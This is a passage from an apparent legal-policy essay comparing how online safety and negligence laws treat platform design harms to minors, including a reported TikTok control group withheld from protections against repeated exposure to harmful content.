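| Online Safety Act, children's duties | Kinds of content and how they spread | Failure to assess or reduce the risks to children |
| American negligence law | Design features | Careless design that contributed to one person's injury |
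| California's AB 1709 | The personalised feed | A covered platform provided the feed to somebody under 16 |
| Proposed KIDS Act, Article 9 | Design for minors | A design intended or likely to encourage compulsive use |

A negligence claim needs the strongest evidence about an individual, because the plaintiff has to show that the design was a substantial cause of her own injury. That is difficult when distress can also lead people to use an app more. The Commission doesn't have to identify an injured person, and evidence that harm is foreseeable can be enough. The lack of long-term experiments on cumulative exposure is therefore a smaller obstacle for the Commission than for a plaintiff in Los Angeles.

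None of these laws expressly requires a platform to calculate each user's exposure share. The Digital Services Act comes closest in practice, because a company can hardly show that its limits on repetition are effective without measuring repetition. The company could measure it in a random sample of users and report how high the share is among the most exposed 1%. Even in a sample, labelling people's viewing by themes such as eating disorders could create health data, so the company would need a lawful basis and strict limits on access.

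TikTok may already have some of the best evidence on how much a platform can reduce repeated exposure. Martin reports that an internal review, made public by Bloomberg, described a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One member, Chase Nasca, died by suicide at 16, in February 2022. TikTok had been showing him many videos about sadness and suicide. His death can't show whether the changes would have protected him. But if TikTok chose the group at random and kept the viewing records, comparing the group with other users would show how much the changes reduced repetition.

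The Commission could use the same records to judge whether dispersion was effective, while an American plaintiff could use them to argue that TikTok knew about a danger and withheld a remedy. TikTok could reply that it needed a control group to learn whether the remedy worked. That defence would be more convincing if the group had included only adults and TikTok had ended the test as soon as it had an answer.
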